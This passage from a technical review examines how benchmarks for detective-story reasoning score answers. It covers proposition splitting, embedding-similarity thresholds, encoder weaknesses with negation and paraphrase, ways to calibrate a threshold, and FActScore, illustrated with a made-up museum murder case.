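In EVAR, GPT-5.5 splits the answer into propositions, while the reference propositions come from the benchmark's gold annotations. GPT-5.5 receives only the answer when it does the split. This is a good precaution because it keeps GPT-5.5 from rewording the answer to fit the reference, but it also means GPT-5.5 can't deliberately match its split to how finely the reference divides the motive.

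When people write the reference, they choose the points that matter and give each a line. A program that splits a model's answer has to include everything in it, whether or not it matters to the marker, and works from the answer's own phrasing. The resulting mismatch affects some systems more than others. Splitting the reference badly changes the standard for every system, but a badly split answer changes only that system's score, and the splitter's accuracy may depend on how the system writes.

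Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They used no human adjudication, and they warn that GPT-5.5's errors and preferences may affect the absolute scores, particularly when GPT-5.5 is also one of the models being tested.

Fan and colleagues split both the prediction and the reference. If the same program splits both, its biases partly cancel out, since a splitter that keeps each motive whole will tend to do so in both texts. But the program can then also introduce errors into the reference list, for instance by leaving out a clause of the reference solution. It would be sensible to have a person check that list once, since every later score depends on it.

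### How well models split, and how finely they should

In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model-written splits with human ones. They collected 635 examples, each a sentence with a human-written list of its atomic facts. The best setup used Gemini-3-Pro, took one sentence at a time, and replaced pronouns in a separate step before splitting. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 81.8 out of 100. The score was 79.8 without the pronoun step, 78.8 when the model replaced pronouns and split the text in a single pass, and 80.1 when it split a whole response at once.

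The 81.8 reflects word overlap, not the percentage of facts that the model got right. Wan and colleagues compared facts with Rouge-1, which measures the overlap of single words, and took the best overlap for each fact. "Marsh sold the forged paintings" and "Marsh bought the forged paintings" share four of their five words and score 0.8, although they describe opposite sides of a deal. The near-synonymous "Marsh sold forgeries" and "Marsh peddled fakes" share one word in three and score 0.33. The comparison between setups is still informative, because the same flaw affects all of them.

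Huang's measures use entailment instead of word overlap. *Completeness* is the probability, according to a trained model, that the propositions taken together support the original text. *Correctness* is the share of propositions that the original supports. *Semantic entropy* measures how varied the list is: a program groups propositions that overlap in meaning into clusters and computes

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

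where P(C) is the share of propositions in cluster C. With natural logarithms, four distinct propositions give 1.39. If two of the four are paraphrases of each other, the value falls to 1.04, and an unsplit text gives 0.

On Huang's test set, Qwen3-32B scored 95.7% for completeness and 94.8% for correctness. A 0.78-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 93.7% and 99.0%. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62 against 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, but its completeness was 24% and its correctness 11%. It produced many varied propositions, but the text supported few of them, so entropy means little without the other two measures. The test texts contain only 1.53 atomic claims on average. Qwen3-32B also generated the training data for the scoring model, which may inflate its scores.

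A good split doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. Huang ran seven fact-checking programs on whole claims and then on claims split by the small trained model, counting a split claim as supported only if all its parts were. Accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, fell for all seven programs, and the best program's fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. With splits by GPT-4, three programs improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Huang attributes the losses to the rule for combining the parts, since one minor detail that is hard to verify can cause a true claim to be marked unsupported. Recall avoids this problem because it gives partial credit.

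Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked directly at how fine a split should be. They define

atomicity = log₂(number of atomic facts)

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. P1, with its forgeries and their discovery, would have atomicity 1. They started from human-annotated atomic facts about claims by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, merged them in pairs up to level 4, or sixteen facts, and split them further to reach level −1, where some of the pieces are trivial ("String exists", about a poetry collection of that name). Then they measured how confident different verifiers were at each level. A verifier here is a language model together with a method of checking, such as retrieving passages, and its confidence is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".

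With retrieved passages, verifier confidence was highest at level 0 for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, level 1 for an older Llama model, and level 2 for a fine-tuned T5 model. The T5 result is weak evidence of a real difference between levels, since that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all of them.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small policy that decides, claim by claim, whether to split further, and rewarded it when the verifier's confidence rose. Compared with four fixed ways of splitting, it raised confidence by 0.07 on average, and raised accuracy by 0.12 on PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts. But using confidence as the target can lower accuracy. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, the policy was less accurate than all four fixed ways under every method of checking. With retrieval, for example, its accuracy was 0.65, against 0.81 to 0.89 for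 the others.

None of these verifiers compares two propositions by embedding, so the study doesn't show which level suits SABA or EVAR. It does undermine the assumption that finer splitting is always better. For recall, the text should presumably be split as finely as the reference list, but a splitter without access to the list can't reliably match its level.

Vethiappan and colleagues found a further drawback of fine splits. In their task, a model labels a photograph as supporting a statement, contradicting it or leaving it open. When the model judged the whole statement at once, its accuracy fell from 77.4% for statements with one atomic fact to 63.7% for those with four or more. Part of this fall occurs because "leaving it open" is the hardest label and becomes more common as statements get longer. Statements with four or more facts also make up under 1% of the test set.

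Splitting helped only if the model saw all the facts together. Having the model judge each fact in isolation and combining the verdicts with a rule corrected 468 mistakes but introduced 644 new ones, a net loss of about one percentage point over 17,901 test items. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) likewise found that language models still struggle to stay logically consistent across the atomic parts of a statement. An encoder that embeds propositions one at a time also has no context beyond the words of each proposition.

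### Sentences that resist splitting

Some sentences contain clauses that their author never asserts. If a splitter extracts such a clause as a separate proposition, the answer gets credit for a claim it didn't make. All the examples in the table concern the museum case.

| Sentence in the answer | Unsound result | Sound result |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard did not enter the kitchen or touch the tea" | "The guard touched the tea" | Two propositions, both negated |
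| "Marsh did not kill Holt for money" | "Marsh did not kill Holt" | Keep whole |
| "Either Marsh or the conservator sold forged paintings" | "Marsh sold forged paintings" | Keep whole |
| "If Holt reported the forgeries, Marsh would lose his post" | "Holt reported the forgeries" | Keep whole |
| "The dealer said that Marsh was selling fakes" | "Marsh was selling fakes" | Keep whole |
| "Marsh may have feared that Holt would report him" | "Marsh feared that Holt would report him" | Keep whole, with "may" |

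An answer that contained only the either/or sentence and the hedged one could thus match R1 and R3 and score 2/3 without asserting either. A model that hasn't solved the case would naturally hedge, so this error would raise the scores of answers that should score low.

Keeping track of who said what matters more in detective stories than in most texts, because suspects lie. Attribution is easily lost in splitting, as an example from Hosseini and colleagues shows. In a news text, a father says that despite his six-figure salary the family will struggle to pay for his son's university. One of the resulting propositions correctly keeps "has said", but another presents the six-figure salary as fact, and "despite" is lost entirely. Eliav and colleagues give an example of a more careful split. They divide the claim that charity can be wrong when people do it with the wrong intentions or when it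 perpetuates dependency into two sub-claims, each of which keeps "can be" and its own "when".

Pronouns cause a different kind of error. In "Marsh killed Holt because she knew", "she" must be Holt, because Marsh is a man. If both were women, a splitter would need the rest of the answer to tell who "she" is, and a wrong guess would produce a fluent proposition about the wrong person.

An entailment check catches most of the errors in the table. "Marsh may have feared a report" doesn't entail that he feared one, and an either/or sentence doesn't entail either half. Huang's correctness measure and the similar *soundness* measure of Eliav and colleagues should both reject these splits.

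### What happens to "because"

A splitter can turn "Marsh killed Holt because she knew" into "Marsh killed Holt" and "Holt knew about the forgeries". Both follow from the sentence in its context, so the split passes that check, but it omits that Holt's knowledge was Marsh's motive.

Eliav and colleagues treat a sentence as equivalent to a conjunction of smaller facts. That works for "Marsh sold forged paintings and Holt found out", which is true whenever both parts are. It fails for "Marsh killed Holt because Holt knew about the forgeries", unless the causal link is included as a separate fact. If Marsh killed Holt over an inheritance, it could still be true that Marsh killed Holt and that Holt knew about the forgeries.

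A completeness check should detect the loss, because the two propositions together don't entail the original sentence. But Huang trained the completeness model on incomplete splits made by deleting whole propositions from complete ones, so it learned to detect a missing fact, but perhaps not a missing connection between two facts that are both present.

Recall has the same problem, since two answers that yield the same propositions get the same score however they connect them. A model that cites the key-card record and the moved tea tin as evidence against Marsh could get the same evidence score as one that mentions both in passing and accuses the dealer on a hunch. This is a particular problem for Fan and colleagues, who set out to fix models' failure to connect facts. In their example, ordinary models notice that a character went upstairs and that poison was stored there, but don't put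 the two together.

EVAR's content types restore some of the link. None of R1 to R3 states that Marsh killed Holt for these reasons, but the heading "motive" implies it. If GPT-5.5 classifies "Holt knew about the forgeries" as intent, it in effect treats the fact as a reason offered by the answer. If the answer mentions the fact only in passing, GPT-5.5 may classify it as evidence, where it can't match a motive proposition. But the score doesn't show this classification, which links a fact to the crime in general, not to another fact. EVAR's reasoning system is stricter about this than its scoring. It excludes inferred motives and causal bridges when it first splits the story into source-linked claims, and it must later check such inferences separately as hypotheses.

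A benchmark could list the causal link as a separate proposition. The reference would then contain "Marsh killed Holt", "Holt knew about the forgeries" and "Marsh killed Holt because Holt knew about the forgeries". Under the strict marker, an answer that stated the two facts but gave an inheritance as the motive would score 2/3. An answer that gave the right motive would score 3/3 only if the splitter divided it into the same three propositions. A splitter that followed the rule against overlap and kept the "because" clause whole would return only the third. The answer with the right motive would then score 1/3, half as much as the answer with the wrong one.

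## When embedding similarity counts two propositions as the same

The score depends on the assumption that two propositions make the same claim if their similarity reaches the threshold. Liu and colleagues say that a low threshold can match propositions that share a topic but differ in meaning, while a high one can reject good paraphrases because their wording differs. They say that a fixed threshold balances the two errors, but they report no measurement of either at 0.8. Fan and colleagues, who use a threshold of 0.5, present their recall scores as a measure of "evidence grounding", so a false match would make an answer appear better grounded than it is.

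A threshold can balance these errors only if paraphrases generally have higher similarities than propositions with different meanings. The table shows why they might not, using five altered versions of R3 ("Marsh feared that Holt would report him"). Word overlap is the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Change to R3 | Result | Same claim? | Word overlap |
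|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Marsh never feared that Holt would report him" | No | 0.88 |
| Swapped roles | "Holt feared that Marsh would report her" | No | 0.75 |
| Weaker claim | "Marsh feared that somebody would report him" | No | 0.75 |
| Changed time | "Marsh feared that Holt had reported him" | No | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | "Marsh was afraid of being turned in by Holt" | Yes | 0.14 |

The only sentence that should match R3 shares the fewest words with it. The change of time matters because, if Holt had already reported Marsh, he could no longer prevent it by killing her. *Sentence Smith* (2025) automates edits of this kind to test encoders. Its five types are negation, swapped roles, a missing detail, an antonym, and a more general word. Using a more general word can make a true sentence false, as when "penguins can't fly" becomes "birds can't fly."

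No symmetric measure can correctly score both directions of a match between R3 and the weaker claim that Marsh feared a report from somebody. R3 entails the weaker claim, but the weaker claim doesn't entail R3. An answer that states only the weaker claim should therefore not recover R3. If the weaker claim were the reference, an answer that states R3 should recover it. Cosine similarity is the same in both cases because it ignores which proposition is the reference.

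### What an encoder learns from its training

Developers train sentence encoders on pairs of texts that belong together. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, describe a common training objective. For a text *q*, its partner *p*⁺ and a set of other texts *p*⁻, the loss is

−log [ e^sim(*q*, *p*⁺) / ( e^sim(*q*, *p*⁺) + Σ e^sim(*q*, *p*⁻) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum covers all the other texts. Training lowers the loss by moving *q* towards its partner and away from the rest. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and two other texts have 0.1 and 0. The fraction is then 0.54 and the loss 0.62.

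In the standard version, the other texts are partners of randomly chosen examples, so they are usually about something else. An encoder can tell "Butter is cheaper this week" from a sentence about Marsh by topic alone. The negation of *q* is rarely among these texts, but if it were, also with similarity 0.9, the loss would rise to 0.88 and training would push the negation away.

Training on matched pairs can make encoders less sensitive to negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compares 60 encoders and finds that those trained on all available pair data, 1.17 billion pairs, are insensitive to negation. The data include questions paired with their answers. "Marsh feared a report" and "Marsh did not fear a report" both answer "Did Marsh fear a report?", so training can pull their embeddings towards that of the same question. SABA and EVAR use the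 encoders all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, where "all" refers to this mixture of training data.

The usual tests don't require an encoder to recognize identical claims either. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes a standard benchmark for textual similarity, with scores converted to run from 0 to 1. A pair of sentences gets 0.2 if they only share a topic, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but important information differs or is missing. MPNet's similarities correlate well with these human ratings (0.86), but an encoder can do well on such a scale without treating a negation as a different claim.

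Embeddings may still contain information that the cosine similarity between them hardly reflects. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) derived different vectors for the same sentence from one language model. For two of their four models, two of these vectors had a cosine similarity near zero, yet classifiers trained on either did about equally well on linguistic tasks. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which plain cosine similarity doesn't capture. They studied base language models, not MiniLM or MPNet.

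### Direct tests of the two encoders

*Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022) reports average similarities for both encoders on two collections of sentence pairs. The first contains pairs of news sentences that people labelled as paraphrases or not. The second contains only the clearly similar and clearly dissimilar pairs from a textual similarity test set.

| | MiniLM (SABA) | MPNet (EVAR) |
|---|---|---|
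| News: paraphrases | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| News: not paraphrases | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Similarity test: similar pairs | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Similarity test: dissimilar pairs | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Both thresholds look reasonable on the similarity test, but on the news sentences SABA's threshold of 0.5 is far below the average for pairs that are not paraphrases. EVAR's 0.8 is better because it falls between the averages for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, but averages don't show how many pairs are on the wrong side of the threshold. Propositions about one murder are probably more like the news sentences, because even the news pairs that aren't paraphrases are related. The comparison is rough because the news sentences are longer than atomic propositions.

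The paper also compared the similarity of every paraphrase with that of every non-paraphrase, 2,953,956 combinations in all. The non-paraphrase had the higher similarity in 25% of them for MiniLM and 22% for MPNet. Subtracting these error rates from 1 gives the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.75 for MiniLM and 0.78 for MPNet. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. If two paraphrases score 0.84 and 0.70 and three non-paraphrases score 0.81, 0.66 and 0.60, the paraphrase scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every negative example scores higher than every positive one. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold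 can't explain a low AUROC.

The evidence about MPNet is worse on negation. Truong and colleagues compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity of 0.81, "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had 0.78, and a sentence saying that there isn't enough evidence for the claim had 0.72. At EVAR's threshold, the contradiction would count as a match but the agreement would not. Truong and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

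Each item in the NevIR benchmark has two contrasting queries and two documents, and an encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time, while MPNet succeeded 8.1%. An encoder can do worse than chance because, if it overlooks negation, it tends to prefer the same document for both queries, which is wrong for one of them.

Cao gave MPNet an easier task, choosing between a paraphrase of a sentence and the sentence with a simple negation. MPNet chose the paraphrase 71.45% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On a harder test, with three candidates that combine negations and antonyms (as in "not innocent" for "guilty"), it scored 31.32%, slightly below the 33.33% from guessing. Eight newer encoders averaged 77.25% on the first test and 58.64% on the second, so part of the weakness is specific to MPNet.

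The closest evidence on swapped roles concerns an older encoder, Sentence-BERT. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) tested it on sentence pairs built by scrambling words, in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases both share most of their words. Sentence-BERT gave the paraphrases an average similarity of 0.97 and the non-paraphrases 0.96.

The problem with negation has been known for years. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that negated sentence pairs had higher average similarity than similar pairs under all six models tested, though the comparison used only 13 negated pairs and 11 similar ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example from grading, with a different encoder,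 in which the negated reference answer ranked second in similarity to the reference, almost as close as the model's own conclusion.

### Separating wording from meaning

Most of these tests confound meaning with word overlap, because a negation usually keeps nearly all the words of the original while a paraphrase replaces many of them. If the negation gets the higher similarity, the encoder might be unable to represent negation, or it might represent it but give more weight to shared words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) presents an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations.

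Frias had a language model generate variants of each starting text in a two-by-two design. One factor is whether the variant keeps the original decision or reverses it, and the other is whether it keeps the original wording. Applied to R3, the design would look like this:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | "Marsh worried that Holt would report him" | "Marsh was afraid of being turned in by Holt" |
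| Opposite claim | "Marsh never feared that Holt would report him" | "The thought of Holt turning him in left Marsh calm" |

Without the balanced design, people building a test tend to compare the bottom left cell with the top right one. In Frias's texts, naturally written reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites. The balanced design compares cells within a column, where the overlap is similar.

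The test used two tasks with ten starting texts each, for 80 pairs in all, and nine encoder configurations. The natural comparison gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of task and configuration, and at most 0.04 in the others. Nearly every reversal scored as more similar to the original than any of the faithful rewrites did. Within columns, the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The strongest two configurations, from the bge and mxbai families, separated complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both kept about 72% overlap. So some encoders represent the difference between a statement and its reversal, but differences in wording usually affect similarity more.

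A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Frias tested five thresholds used in existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95, and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of non-matching pairs rejected. Over 90 combinations of configuration, threshold and task, the median was 0.525 and the maximum was 0.700, where chance is 0.5.

One of the five thresholds is 0.8, the default that the open-source framework LlamaIndex uses when grading answers by their similarity to a reference. This rule is very close to EVAR's. On Frias's texts, the 0.8 threshold accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

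Frias also tested a program in actual use that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same, with a threshold equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.60. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that broke the meaning. One of the 56 changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.9608. The lowest similarity among them was 0.832, so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught none of them either. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity were even harder to detect than negations. For changes from "must" to "should", the AUROC was 0 on one set of texts and 0.125 on another. Frias hadn't balanced the wording in these two sets, so the low values partly reflect word overlap. Still, small changes of this kind often matter in a detective story, where a witness may have seen Marsh at nine or at ten.

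The experiment is small, with ten pairs per cell and labels from one annotator. One model generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions. Frias names encoders from five families (nomic, e5, bge, mxbai and gte) but doesn't identify all seven underlying models. The paper doesn't mention MiniLM or MPNet, so its figures don't give error rates for SABA or EVAR.

The texts also differ from a benchmark's because Frias's reversals are edits of the original, whereas a model that answers a detective question has never seen the reference. Its wrong statements will usually be in its own words, as its correct ones are, and won't have an overlap of 0.72 with the reference. The nearly complete inversion in the natural comparison is therefore unlikely in SABA or EVAR. The risk is greater when a fact can be stated in only a few ways. For example, a model that accuses the wrong person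 might write "The dealer had been selling forged paintings", which differs from R1 only in the culprit.

### Hallucinations that stay on topic

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, studied errors that models made on their own, rather than sentences edited to mislead an encoder. The task was to detect *hallucinations*, here meaning statements in an answer that the supplied documents don't support. The main detector gave equal weight to the similarity between the answer and the closest document, an entailment score, and a comparison of individual words. Sinha set its threshold to catch 95% of the hallucinated answers, then measured the false-positive rate, the share of faithful answers it also flagged.

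| Test data | Source of the errors | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Embedding similarity alone also reached 100% on HaluEval. The swapped answers were easy to detect because they belonged to other questions. In a check of 30 HaluEval examples, Sinha found that 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error. Such answers stay close to the source in topic and style. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because about 92% of the dataset's 238 texts contain hallucinations, leaving roughly 19 faithful ones at most.

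The false-positive rate falls if the detector has to catch fewer than 95% of errors, but on HaluEval it was still 90% when the detector had to catch only 80%. Sinha compared whole answers with source documents instead of matching single propositions, so these rates don't transfer to proposition recall. The study does show that a matcher can appear to work very well when the wrong answers are off topic and fail when they are plausible, as wrong theories of a murder usually are.

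### Why 0.8 is not a fixed standard

The meaning of a similarity of 0.8 depends on the encoder that produced it. Cao tested encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly or completely unrelated, between 0 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most encoders gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them 0.6 to 1. With an E5 encoder, SABA's threshold of 0.5 would accept practically every pair. The study of 60 encoders therefore adjusts each encoder's similarities by a baseline, the average over 250,000 random sentence pairs. This makes encoders easier to compare but doesn't fix the errors with negation.

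The right threshold also depends on which texts the program compares. With Sentence-BERT, Mahajan and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.03 or less between sentences on different topics. Related sentences that weren't paraphrases averaged 0.56 for questions from a website, 0.68 for news sentences and 0.96 for the scrambled collection. The propositions in a detective case share a victim, a few suspects and usually a room. Even "Holt had discovered the forgeries" and "Marsh had been selling forged paintings" both concern the forgeries. A threshold that works for unrelated sentences may be far too low for propositions like these.

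Similarity scores also vary among paraphrases. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in the website questions, the average similarity to the original was 0.916. With three replacements it was 0.791, too low to count as a match at a threshold of 0.8. In Frias's experiment, the best threshold for variants with similar wording differed from the best one for variants with different wording by a median of 0.264, and when scoring, the kind of variant is not known in advance.

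Even with one threshold for every system, wording may account for part of the difference between two scores. EVAR writes its answer from claims that the story states explicitly and from hypotheses it has verified. If the annotators also stayed close to the story's words, EVAR's propositions could have higher similarities than those of a system that makes the same points in different words. Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

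### How to calibrate a threshold

A benchmark's authors can measure both kinds of error before they score any model.

The first measurement compares every pair of same-type propositions within each case's reference list and counts the pairs that reach the threshold. The authors listed these propositions separately because they regarded them as different claims, so each pair that reaches the threshold is a false match unless a person finds that it is a duplicate. A list of *n* propositions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At one proposition per clue, EVAR's 100 complex stories would provide more than 8,000 pairs without any new labelling.

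For the second measurement, people or models paraphrase the reference propositions, and a person checks that each paraphrase makes the same claim as the original. The rate of missed matches is the share of paraphrases whose similarity to the original falls below the threshold.

In the museum case, suppose the similarity is 0.66 between references R1 and R2, 0.55 between R2 and R3, and 0.41 between R1 and R3. Suppose also that we have one verified paraphrase of each reference, and that its similarity to that reference is 0.81 for R1, 0.90 for R2 and 0.74 for R3. All six values are invented.

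| Threshold | False matches between references | Missed paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Different references rarely contradict each other, so the first measurement doesn't test negations, swapped roles or the wrong culprit, and 0.7 looks ideal here even though it can accept propositions with these errors. For example, if "Marsh never feared that Holt would report him" had a similarity of 0.88 with R3 (an invented figure), it would pass at all three thresholds. A threshold high enough to reject it would also reject two of the three paraphrases. Calibration therefore needs a third set, made of reference propositions edited to change their meaning. If that set's similarity scores overlap heavily with those of the paraphrases, changing the threshold won't help and the benchmark needs a different matcher.

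Even a low rate of false matches can matter, because each reference has many chances to find a partner. Suppose an answer omits a clue but contains ten other evidence statements, each with a 5% chance of reaching the threshold by mistake. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With a 1% chance for each, it is still about 0.10. One-to-one matching lowers these figures, since some of the ten statements will already have partners. Even so, a benchmark's error rate per pair should be much lower than the error that is acceptable in the final score.

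Researchers should choose the threshold on some cases and measure the errors on others, preferably with paraphrases by different writers. In Frias, for example, one attempted repair was a rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap, and its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set of rewrites but 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. Publishing recall at several thresholds would also let readers see whether the ranking of systems depends on the choice of threshold.

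### Other ways to match propositions

The smallest change would be to replace the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents NegMPNet, a version of EVAR's encoder trained further on negated sentences. Its similarity scores correlated at 0.72 with human ratings on the paper's own test set. But Truong and colleagues found that it scored 18% on NevIR, still below chance, and did worse than the original MPNet on queries that exclude something.

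Truong and colleagues trained their own version on 31,000 sentences, each with four negations to push away and two hedged versions to pull closer. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. NevIR accuracy rose from 8% to 41%. The average over 56 general tests fell from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger loss in retrieval. The hedged examples are a drawback for scoring detective stories because they teach the encoder to place "Marsh may have feared a report" close to "Marsh feared a report", and a model that only suggests a motive shouldn't get credit for asserting it.

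Cao's method leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to dimensions that help separate paraphrases from negations. With weights learned from only 200 examples, MPNet's accuracy on the harder negation test rose from 32% to 45%, though more than half the answers were still wrong.

An entailment model is a more natural matcher, since it reads both propositions together and can represent direction. For R3, an ideal one would label the negation a contradiction and find no entailment in either direction for the swapped roles. It would accept only the paraphrase in both directions. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a distance of this kind between atomic claims *c* and *c′*:

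*d*(*c*, *c′*) = 1 − ½ [ *p*(*c* ⇒ *c′*) + *p*(*c′* ⇒ *c*) ]

where *p*(*c* ⇒ *c′*) is the model's probability that *c* entails *c′*. They prefer it to cosine similarity because cosine can place contradictory claims close together. The paper sets out a design and doesn't yet report results for it.

Averaging the two directions is risky for a matcher because a one-way entailment can look like half a match. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 that R3 entails the vaguer "somebody" sentence and 0.04 that the "somebody" sentence entails R3 (both numbers are invented). The average is 0.51. Taking the lower value, as Hosseini and colleagues do when they compare propositions, gives 0.04.

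For recall, however, a two-way test is stricter than necessary. It would reject P1 ("Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes") as a match for R2 ("Holt had discovered the forgeries") because P1 also names the seller, even though the answer contains the reference claim. Recall only requires that the predicted proposition entail the reference. Any errors in the prediction's extra detail should count against precision instead.

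Existing entailment models have been disappointing at related tasks. When Frias used one in place of cosine similarity, its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of rewrites and 0.533 on the second (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the result doesn't show whether the model was somewhat better or somewhat worse than chance. On HaluEval, Sinha found a false-positive rate of 100% for one entailment model and 57% for a combination of two. Neither study used atomic propositions, which are shorter and might be easier, so an entailment matcher would need its own test on statements from detective stories.

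A language model can also act as the judge, as in some clinical benchmarks. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers (confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%), but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The other methods were required to catch 95%, so the fair comparison is with embeddings at a 67% detection rate, where Sinha estimates they would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current ones should do better.

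A judge would fit easily into EVAR, which already uses GPT-5.5 to extract propositions and to label claims as supported or not. The same model could compare the predicted and reference lists and identify which predicted proposition, if any, states each reference proposition. It would be cheaper to keep the encoder, with a threshold low enough to let most paraphrases through, and have the judge accept or reject each pair it picks out. The judge would then have to catch any contradictions among those pairs.

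The main disadvantage of a judge is that its decisions are harder to reproduce. Its provider can change or withdraw the model, while anyone can download MPNet and get the same similarities. A judge may also favour answers written in its own style. It would need the same calibration as a threshold, on a mix of paraphrases it should accept and edited references it should reject.

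## Recall compared with FActScore and other measures of factual precision

Recall misses unsupported claims even when the matching is perfect. If a model adds that Marsh had gambling debts, and the story never mentions any, the statement matches nothing in the reference and recall stays the same. Measures of factual precision, of which FActScore (2023) is the best known, count how many of the model's own claims a trusted source supports.

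### How FActScore works

For an answer *y*, let *A* be the list of atomic facts it states, and let *C* be a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The answer's score is

f(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / |*A*|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines to answer don't count.

Min and colleagues assume that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They tested FActScore on biographies, with English Wikipedia as the source, because biographies fit these assumptions reasonably well. A detective story fits them badly because its suspects contradict each other and readers can disagree about whether a passage shows that Marsh feared a report. Min and colleagues rule out sources whose texts frequently conflict.

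FActScore tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which can search the web. Each system wrote biographies of the same 183 people, all of whom have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

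| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Same, with refusals counted as 0 | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

These systems are long out of date, but the table shows how much the treatment of refusals matters. ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points if refusals are excluded and by 7.7 if they score zero. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones.

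Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. For each fact, it retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. One variant adds a second check, based on how probable the fact's words are, and accepts the fact only if it passes both. They report an error below 2%, but only by using the best variant for each system, which somebody scoring a new model wouldn't know in advance. The variant with both checks missed the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Without the second check, the same language model was only 0.1 points off for PerplexityAI, but 14.1 off for InstructGPT and 17.1 off for ChatGPT.

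This error is a difference between two averages, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out. Labelling every fact by a coin toss would give a score of 50%, which is 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score. ChatGPT with retrieval was off by 5.1 points, although it judged individual facts better than the variant with two methods did. Errors can also cancel out in proposition recall, where false matches can offset missed ones.

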